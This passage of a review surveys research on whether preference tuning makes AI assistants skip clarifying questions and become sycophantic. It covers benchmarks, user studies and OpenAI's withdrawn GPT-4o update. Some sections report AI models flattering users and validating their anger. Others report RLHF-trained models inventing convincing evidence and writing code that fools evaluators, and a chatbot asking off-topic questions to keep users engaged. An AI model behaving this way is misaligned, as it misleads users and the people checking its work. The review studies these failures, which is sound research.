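### Is the single reply to blame?

Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used DPO to teach models to ask useful questions, by preferring the replies that led to better results. This counts against the idea that learning from preferences inevitably makes models stop asking, and it suggests that judging one reply at a time is part of the problem. The best evidence is Wu and colleagues' test with different numbers of future turns, because it kept the scoring rule the same, but it covers only one task with one simulated user.

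Scoring more of the conversation isn't enough either. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with the role-playing user and scored whole conversations, but the assistant still did no better with people than the untrained one.

These experiments also replaced human choices with scores from judges that had access to the user's goal. That change may matter as much as the number of turns, since people comparing finished conversations about the Cambridge trip could still vote 60:40 for the assistant that guessed. None of the groups had the same people rank single replies and then the conversations that followed, which would show how much seeing the whole conversation changes people's preferences.

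## How released assistants behave in conversation

Most of the experiments so far used small models that researchers trained themselves. Released assistants have had far more training, and people use them for their own problems. Researchers can use logs of those conversations to measure how often users have to correct an assistant, but not to identify which part of its training is responsible.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs from two chat services with conversations between people. The logs include 55,344 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to several OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chat service, which also ran on OpenAI's models. The 490 conversations between people come from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another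 asks for help with tasks such as booking a hotel.

GPT-4o-mini labelled each message. The labels cover signs of trouble as well as the familiar grounding acts. In a repair, the user corrects a misunderstanding directly, for example by saying they wanted JavaScript, not Python. In a reformulation, the user rewords the same request. Three of the researchers checked the labels on 108 messages, and GPT-4o-mini did reasonably well overall. But only seven of those messages were clarifications, so its accuracy on that label is very uncertain.

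### Who does the work of grounding

Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while the human assistants in MultiWOZ did so in 5%. Users repaired misunderstandings in 18% of their turns with models and 3% of their turns with human assistants. They reformulated requests in 5% of their turns with models and 4% with human assistants.

The paper may have swapped the 18% for repairs and the 5% for reformulations. It reports that 10.7% of WildChat sessions restart a recent one with a corrected or reworded request, and that this exceeds the rate of repair, which is hard to reconcile with a repair rate of 18%. A swap wouldn't change the overall contrast, because repairs and reformulations together make up 23% of user turns with models and 7% with people.

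Shaikh and colleagues' headline result on clarification is weaker because it compares models with users, who have a different role. They report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, with models clarifying in 2% of their turns and users in 6%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so on this measure the models clarified as often as people in the same role.

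The models may still have asked too rarely. An open request for a cover letter may need more clarification than a hotel booking, so a rate of 2% could be reasonable in MultiWOZ and too low in WildChat. Comparing the logs can't settle this because the tasks differ, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that this makes direct comparisons difficult.

The evidence on follow-ups is better because it accounts for the difference in roles. Users followed up 15.6 times as often as the models did, but only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants did. Some of this gap must come from the tasks. Someone taking a booking has to ask about dates and guest numbers, whereas someone writing a story on request can just write it. A user's follow-up can also be a new request, such as asking for a longer story, so a user who makes many such requests raises the ratio even if the assistant behaves no differently.

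The models also produced many acknowledgments, although in the earlier simulations GPT-3.5 produced far fewer than people did. The earlier count included only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, while this one also includes messages like "I understand" followed by a full story.

Problems also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, 12% of first user turns signalled a problem, but after one such turn the chance of another was 30%. In Bing Chat, the corresponding figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe early failures as cascading into later ones, though part of the pattern is probably due to some requests being hard from beginning to end.

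### Requests that should prompt a question

To test models directly, the researchers built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to forecast what a user would do next from the user's message alone. This is difficult, and the forecaster scored 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. They kept requests for which the forecast was correct and especially confident.

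On RIFTS, the right response to a request is a clarifying question if the user went on to correct the assistant or clear something up, and a follow-up question if the user followed up. The remaining requests need no question.

Seven released models, given no special instructions, hardly ever asked questions. They averaged 23% on the 578 test requests, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27%. A model that never asked anything would score about 24%, because 139 of the requests call for no question. The models behaved correctly on 96% of those 139 requests and on about 2% of the rest, which do call for one.

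It is less clear that the assistants should have asked a clarifying question every time. One RIFTS request is "I need to remove a heart", which could concern surgery, a drawing or a social media post, so a question makes sense. For another, "What causes tailbone pain?", a short list of causes would be a reasonable answer, and the user could then say which symptoms they have. When users clarify after an answer, they show that the answer wasn't enough, but they might have liked a question even less.

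The researchers also let a forecaster decide when to instruct Llama 3.1 8B to ask, which raised its score to 54%. That score is inflated because a forecaster trained in the same way had selected the test requests. Still, a line in the prompt got the model to ask without retraining.

### When the instructions say to ask

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, most of them written by language models. For example, "Please tell me about the seal" could refer to an animal or a stamp. The prompt tells each model to ask a question if the request is unclear and to answer otherwise.

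After an initial clarifying question, one of six simulated users replies. One gives a clear answer, and another refuses to say more and tells the assistant to go ahead. In both cases, the assistant should answer. The other four give vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong replies, and the assistant should ask again. The table covers seven of the ten models and shows how often each did the right thing. The column for unclear replies averages the results for those four users.

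| Model | Asked about the first request | Asked again after an unclear reply | Answered after a clear reply | Answered after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 81% | 69% | 41% |
| o3 | 72% | 68% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 93% | 49% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 94% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 45% | 97% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 83% | 70% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 74% | 68% | 49% |

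Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early and that this gets worse as a conversation goes on. Average accuracy across the ten models falls from 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second and 49% on the third.

Much of that fall seems to come from the scoring. Every model's second-turn figure is within about a point of its first-turn accuracy multiplied by its average accuracy across the six users, as one would expect if a model had to be right on both turns to get credit. Taken separately, second-turn accuracy averages 71%.

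The errors on that turn also go in both directions. The ten models asked again after 78% of unclear replies, about as often as they had asked the first time, but they also asked again after 34% of clear replies and 56% of refusals. Qwen 2.5 7B tends to answer too early after the first turn, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly make the opposite mistake.

This is very different from RIFTS, where released models almost never asked. The requests differ, but so do the instructions, and ClarifyMT-Bench makes the model choose between asking a question and answering. Its results show how well models choose once told to consider asking, but provide little evidence of what an assistant does by default.

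### Requests that arrive in pieces

An assistant also has to use what the user tells it later in a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete instructions into small pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

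The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering six kinds of task, including code, maths and summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so on tasks with a single right answer, an early wrong attempt didn't count against a model that later answered correctly.

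When the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept about 95% of their performance with the whole instruction, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause of the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. They attribute this to models proposing a full solution too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions and then sticking to their earlier answer. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it reached with the complete instruction.

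The simulated user supplied the missing details whether or not the model asked for them, so waiting would often have been enough. The test therefore measures how well a model uses information more than whether it asks for it. The simulation also leaves out much of what people do, such as objecting to a wrong assumption or giving up. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, but users' objections could make them go better.

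Training can reduce the problem considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to hold off answering while details were missing, using the model's own answers to fully specified requests as targets for its final answers. Its score on the split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The correct answers did not come from human rankings of replies, so developers can improve this kind of coordination without such rankings.

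Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long conversations, covers newer ones, and their results are still uneven. After a user had revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated value, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. Grok 4.5 accounted for lilies being toxic to a user's cat, but then recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats. In both errors, the model failed to apply what the user had said. The benchmark doesn't measure clarifying questions, so it can't show whether newer assistants ask them more often.

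### Do reasoning models ask more?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which could help them notice that something is missing. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) found that these models do ask more questions. The researchers used conversations from a Minecraft building game in which an "architect" describes a structure and a "builder" places the blocks. They stopped each conversation at points that might need clarification and had several models continue it.

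Llama 2 13B generated 276 questions. It generated 303 when instructed to think step by step and 327 when given a worked example of such thinking. DeepSeek-R1 8B, a model trained to reason, generated 354.

The worked example ends with a clarifying question, so Llama 2 may have copied the question as well as the reasoning. The models compared also differ in size and age, not just in reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B asked the most questions, 383, yet unlike DeepSeek-R1 it isn't a dedicated reasoning model. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B asked 278, almost the same as Llama 2. The prompt also required the builder to include a question if an instruction might be unclear.

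Other tests don't show a consistent advantage for reasoning models. On RIFTS, o3-mini asked a clarifying question for 8% of one group of ambiguous requests, compared with 2% for GPT-4o, but their overall scores were the same. In ClarifyMT-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 asked about the first request more often than DeepSeek-V3, whereas o3 asked less often than GPT-4.1. Laban and colleagues found that the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of other models when requests arrived in pieces. Reasoning models' replies were also about a third longer than other models' replies, which gave them more room for assumptions.

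Asking more questions may not be an improvement. The people in the Minecraft game hardly ever asked about an ambiguous "this" or "that". They usually placed some blocks and then asked, "like that?" Madge and colleagues never saw a model do this. As with a short answer, a wrong guess takes little effort to correct if the blocks are easy to move. But in some cases the builder had to redo a lot of work that one early question would have prevented.

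### When users provide the feedback

Once an assistant is in use, developers can learn from its users instead of hiring raters. Users have real needs and see what happens after a reply. But the easiest things to record are whether they keep talking and whether they press a thumbs-up button, and neither shows that their needs were met.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several such signals with BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot. Their data contained 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot and as many from users. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from a BlenderBot message how the user would react, for example by replying at all or replying happily. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one.

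Crowdworkers compared the picked replies with those of the ordinary BlenderBot. In the table, a lead of 12 means the picked replies' win rate was 12 percentage points higher than their loss rate. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for the other columns, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction the classifier looked for | Lead in comparisons | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
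|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply from the user | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Picking the message most likely to get any reply raised the share of BlenderBot's replies that were controversial from 17.0% to 24.5%, possibly because provocation keeps people talking. Picking for joyful replies lowered it to 8.5%. The percentages move in half-point steps, which suggests that each is based on about 200 replies. With that many, the rise could still be chance, but the fall is less likely to be.

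The signal was only whether the user replied once more, although the result is often summarised as a warning about rewarding long conversations. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more turns a user would take, but couldn't train a classifier that worked.

The crowdworkers' favourite signal, a long reply from the user, also made BlenderBot unfriendly more often, so the responses people preferred weren't necessarily friendlier. All the signals in the table led to more requests for information, which suggests that user reactions can favour questions, unlike the rankings in UltraFeedback. But some of the questions were off-topic, and Pang and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot asked them to keep users engaged. A count of questions in a log would include these even though they don't help anyone reach an understanding.

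### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

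OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

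OpenAI says the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI doesn't describe the main signal, which could itself have included human preferences. If so, one kind of preference data was limiting the sycophancy that another kind encouraged. Users also give a thumbs-up to a single reply without seeing an alternative, so the case isn't direct evidence about rankings.

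User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those users' response. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

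### Why these results don't isolate preference tuning

The logs can't show how much preference tuning contributes to the over-responses, because a released assistant goes through several stages of training and the logs record only their combined effect. Preference tuning may play a part, since longer replies tend to win in preference data, but the tendency to answer straight away may start earlier. Shaikh and colleagues cite work by John Hewitt and colleagues which found that models already tend to follow instructions before anyone trains them to, probably because pretraining text includes many articles that give instructions.

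Most assistants' behavior also depends on a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions from the company, and Shaikh and colleagues couldn't see the one for Bing Chat. A company that wants quick answers could write a prompt that discourages questions, and the logs would look much the same as if training had discouraged them. When the GPT-4o update went wrong, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt before it restored the old model.

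Product decisions also affect how conversations go. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it generally does. A free service may attract people who repeat the same request out of curiosity, which would increase restarts. In MultiWOZ, a person had to type every reply, which alone is a good reason to keep replies short.

Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the models also differ in size, data and other training. A clean test would give users the same assistant before and after preference tuning, with the same system prompt and features. The before-and-after experiments on small open models come closer to this, but they don't involve real users. OpenAI says it tests many training changes separately before combining them, so it may have results that show what the thumbs-up signal did by itself, but its public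 account doesn't include them.

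## Do people benefit from the replies they prefer? Experiments with users

Researchers can rarely tell from the logs of released assistants whether a reply that someone liked also helped them. In an experiment, they can record people's approval and also check an outcome the reply was meant to improve, such as whether people got the right answer. Few experiments do this for the same model before and after preference tuning. Most of the evidence is instead about habits that tuning may encourage or discourage, such as asking questions or agreeing with the user.

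The benefits that researchers measure are usually narrow. Of the three meanings of "helpful" in developers' documents, they come closest to the user's interests.

### Approval and correctness

Correctness is the easiest benefit to measure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared correctness with human approval on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

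In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of this kind of reading and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

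Both models had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through SFT. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people checking programs had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

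| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. In the first setting, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Programs written after training were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

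These figures now look much less reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and let a model earn reward unusually easily without doing the task. They describe problems in all three settings, and when they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

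They call their own evidence "not comprehensive", and a failure to replicate one experiment doesn't refute the other two. But until someone repeats the work with sound training, the original work is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The bugs affected only the training, so the findings about evaluators' mistakes still hold. People approved more wrong answers when a model argued for them well, and a rater with only a few minutes per reply could make the same mistake.

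For *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Hussein Mozannar and colleagues measured how productive 243 programmers were on coding tasks with help from one of seven language models, either through autocomplete or in a chat. Models with better benchmark scores made the programmers more productive, though not in proportion to the scores. But programmers' preferences didn't correlate with how well they performed. With only seven models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so preferences may still be of some use as a guide to productivity, but developers can't assume that the coding help people like most is the help that speeds them up.

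### Answering questions first

If users disliked clarifying questions, preference tuning would discourage models from asking them, even where they help. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel about such questions and what they do with the reply that follows.

The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions with an assistant. In one, they had to choose a smart lock and arrange its installation within a week. Each decision had three parts, and each part had one fixed requirement and one open preference, such as whether to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. Half the participants got a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, then got a recommendation that matched their answers. The software chose at random any preference the assistant hadn't asked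 about.

Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the fixed requirements. The researchers didn't warn anyone about this, but participants could find the errors by comparing the recommendations with the requirements listed on the screen.

| | Recommendation straight away | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that it understood what mattered to them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
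| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error in a faulty recommendation | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last, which could be chance.

People can evidently like an assistant that asks questions, at least when it asks only two and both are relevant. Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and few found them a burden. Raters who reject questions may therefore be reacting to poor questions, or to questions about needs the raters had made up.

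It is harder to say whether the questions left people better off. Accepting a correct recommendation that suits one's preferences is a good outcome, and participants who had answered questions asked for fewer changes on grounds of taste (11% of recommendations, compared with 19%). Their acceptance rate was 15 points higher for correct recommendations, but also 13 points higher for faulty ones. Both groups therefore told the two apart about equally well.

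How much this matters depends on how often an assistant makes mistakes. In the experiment, two thirds of the recommendations were faulty, so most of the additional acceptances were of faulty ones. If an assistant instead broke a requirement once in 20 recommendations, and acceptance rose by the same amounts, people would accept about 14 more correct recommendations and fewer than one more faulty one in every 100. They could still be worse off if that one mistake were serious, and they might check even less once they got used to an assistant that was nearly always right.

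The clearest sign of weaker scrutiny is which errors people missed. Among those who had answered the assistant's questions, only 23% named an error in a part it had asked about. When the error was in a part it hadn't asked about, 37% named it, almost the same as the 38% in the other group. For example, the assistant might ask who should install a lock, learn that the user wants to, and recommend a suitable one that takes two weeks to arrive and so misses the deadline.

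Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. The first, from grounding theory, is that when the assistant asks a question and uses the answer, it gives evidence of having understood, and the user may then treat the whole topic as settled. This is evidence that the assistant understood what the user wants, but not that its recommendation meets the requirements. The second is that people look less closely at a recommendation that fits their taste, however the assistant learned about it. Researchers could tell these apart by adding a group whose preferences the assistant already knows, so that it tailors the recommendation without asking.

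The review times may also be shorter simply because participants who answered questions had already read about some of the options and had less new material to take in. The researchers started timing only when the recommendation arrived, so the review times also exclude the time spent on the questions.

The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the lock, and the small bonus for careful answers went to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. With real money at stake, people in both groups would probably check more. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could also do some of the checking, since it has a record of the topics it asked about and could compare those parts of its reply with the user's requirements again before sending it.

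### Approval in a personal conflict

When someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, there is often no reference answer to check a reply against. Preference data still tend to favour agreement, so it matters how agreeable replies affect the people who receive them. Cheng and colleagues, who found that people prefer sycophantic models, tested these effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

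In two of the experiments, participants imagined being a person in a dispute posted to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that person to be in the wrong, but participants weren't told this. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns with a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to either approve or disapprove of what the person had done.

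In every experiment, approving replies made people more convinced that they were in the right. Their ratings on a seven-point scale were 2.0 and 1.5 points higher in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point higher in the live chats. Approving replies also made them less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise make amends, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively.

In the live chats, they nevertheless rated the approving chatbot's replies about half a point higher for quality and their own likelihood of returning to it 0.6 points higher, again on seven-point scales. They also trusted it more. Raters with the same preferences would choose the approving replies, and a developer who trained on those choices would get a model that makes people less inclined to apologise.

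In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its approval influenced them just as much. A warm, human-like tone made no clear difference to their judgments either. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their influence.

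These results mostly concern what participants intended to do, rather than what they did. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person during the study. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The experiments don't show whether anyone later apologised in real life.

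Making amends also may not always have been the better outcome. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is some evidence that the person owed an apology. But no one had judged the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous ones with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot instructed to disapprove could have talked them into an apology they didn't owe.

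The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from approval hardening people's views and how much from disapproval softening them. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

### Agreement in everyday and economic choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and their results look much more reassuring. They gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money, or choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions involved real payments.

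Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a little or a lot. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for up to four minutes, or talked to one with an added instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Every participant went through all three conditions over the ten decisions.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was leaning, and it flattered people more than it criticised them. Yet across all tasks, the gap between people with opposite leanings was about a fifth smaller after a chat than without one. If people had simply absorbed the chatbot's bias, the gap would have grown, because those inclined to give a lot would have given more and those inclined to give little would have given less.

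A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so people who moved towards the middle may have reconsidered a first impulse, or the chatbot may have talked them out of what they really wanted. The tasks with correct answers are better evidence of a benefit. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This gain is small, but it was measured separately from people's preferences, and most studies of preferences have no such measure.

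Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because, even while agreeing with people, it still mentioned points they had overlooked. The more agreeable version did this less, and about 77% of the points it raised supported the person's leaning. Its extra sycophancy cancelled most of the moderating effect, leaving the gap between the two groups roughly as wide as it was without a chat.

People were also more certain of their choices after talking to the more agreeable chatbot than after talking to the ordinary one, but their errors fell by less. The difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

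On a five-point scale, people rated the more agreeable chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference could be chance. All three differences are tiny, so it is more accurate to say that people showed no preference for extra sycophancy than that they disliked it.

The finding surprised many researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly from the social and computer sciences, and 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

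### Why the results seem to clash

The two groups of researchers asked different questions about different kinds of decision:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | How to handle a conflict with someone | Mostly choices about money, effort and forecasts |
| Comparison | Approving or disapproving replies | No chatbot, an ordinary one or a more agreeable one |
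| Outcome | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | The choice itself |
| Version people preferred | The approving one | The ordinary one, very slightly |

The results on what people like are consistent if the chatbots are placed on a scale from disapproving to gushing. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it was probably close to Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which was about as sycophantic as a typical released model. People preferred that level of approval to disapproval, but didn't want more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set sycophancy near the level users like best.

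A preference for the current level of agreement could still cause problems in training. Raters will tend to reward agreement when they compare an ordinary reply with a disapproving one, though not when they compare it with a gushing one. Users can also misjudge a whole model, as they did with the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

Neither experiment tested the alternative developers would most likely consider, a chatbot that is somewhat more candid than current ones but doesn't simply disapprove. It might point out how the friend could have seen the argument, then leave the judgment to the user. People might like this as much as approval, and if so, developers could reduce sycophancy without losing users.

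The experiments' findings on how agreement affects people conflict less than their headlines do. Both found that people hold more firmly to their own side when a chatbot agrees with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that an ordinary chatbot can be better than none, which Cheng and colleagues couldn't test. People with a real conflict might also have been more willing to apologise after an approving chat than after brooding on it alone, but this seems unlikely because the approving replies rarely mentioned the other person.

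The kind of decision probably matters too. A chatbot can explain how tax brackets work or why a lottery is a poor bet, and this information is useful even in a flattering reply. When someone asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has only that person's account, so the most useful thing it can add is the other person's perspective, which approving replies tend to leave out.

People also have more at stake personally when they ask whether they behaved badly. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks involved things like giving money to a stranger, and none required participants to admit having hurt a friend. The researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm when identity or self-image is involved, and cite Cheng and colleagues as suggestive evidence.

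The measured outcomes also differ. Saying that you feel in the right takes no effort, so such ratings may shift more easily than choices involving money. But the apology letters took some effort to write and also showed a large difference, so the type of measurement is unlikely to explain everything. Researchers would learn more by repeating the live chats with one group that gets no advice and another that uses an ordinary chatbot than by comparing approval with disapproval again.

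### What short experiments leave open

All of this evidence comes from brief use. The median participant spent 17 minutes on the clarifying-question experiment and an hour on Conlon and Schwardmann's ten decisions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people read one reply or had one conversation.

Over a longer period, people might learn when to check. Participants in the clarifying-question experiment found out about the planted errors only at the end. A real customer would notice when the lock arrived a week late, and might read the next recommendation more carefully. But if the assistant is usually right, people would see few mistakes to learn from, so they could also become more careless.

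Users take longer to learn whether personal advice was good, and the results are harder to interpret. If a chatbot tells a user after a quarrel that she has nothing to apologise for, and her friend stops calling, she may never connect the two. She may even take the silence as proof that the chatbot was right about the friend. She could stay satisfied with the chatbot for months while its advice did lasting damage.

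Conlon and Schwardmann found that the moderating effect of their ordinary chatbot didn't change noticeably over the ten decisions and was larger for people who used AI at least weekly. Frequent users may have learned to discount flattery, but they also chose to become frequent users, so they may have differed from other people to begin with. The experiment also lasted only an hour, which is too short to show a habit forming.

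Long use could also change whom people ask for advice. Participants who received approval said they were more likely to use the model again, and Cheng and colleagues worry that chatbots could displace human relationships. Whether that makes advice worse depends on whom the chatbot replaces. Cheng and colleagues compared models with popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who can be blunt because they don't know the person asking. A close friend might take that person's side nearly as quickly as a chatbot, but may also know the other person involved and can bring the subject up again later.

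To measure these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different assistants for months and track their purchases, work and relationships as well as how much they liked the assistant. The study would be expensive, and if Cheng and colleagues are right, giving one group a deliberately sycophantic assistant for that long would be hard to justify. Comparing an ordinary assistant with a more candid one would be easier to justify, since neither group would get anything worse than what people already use.
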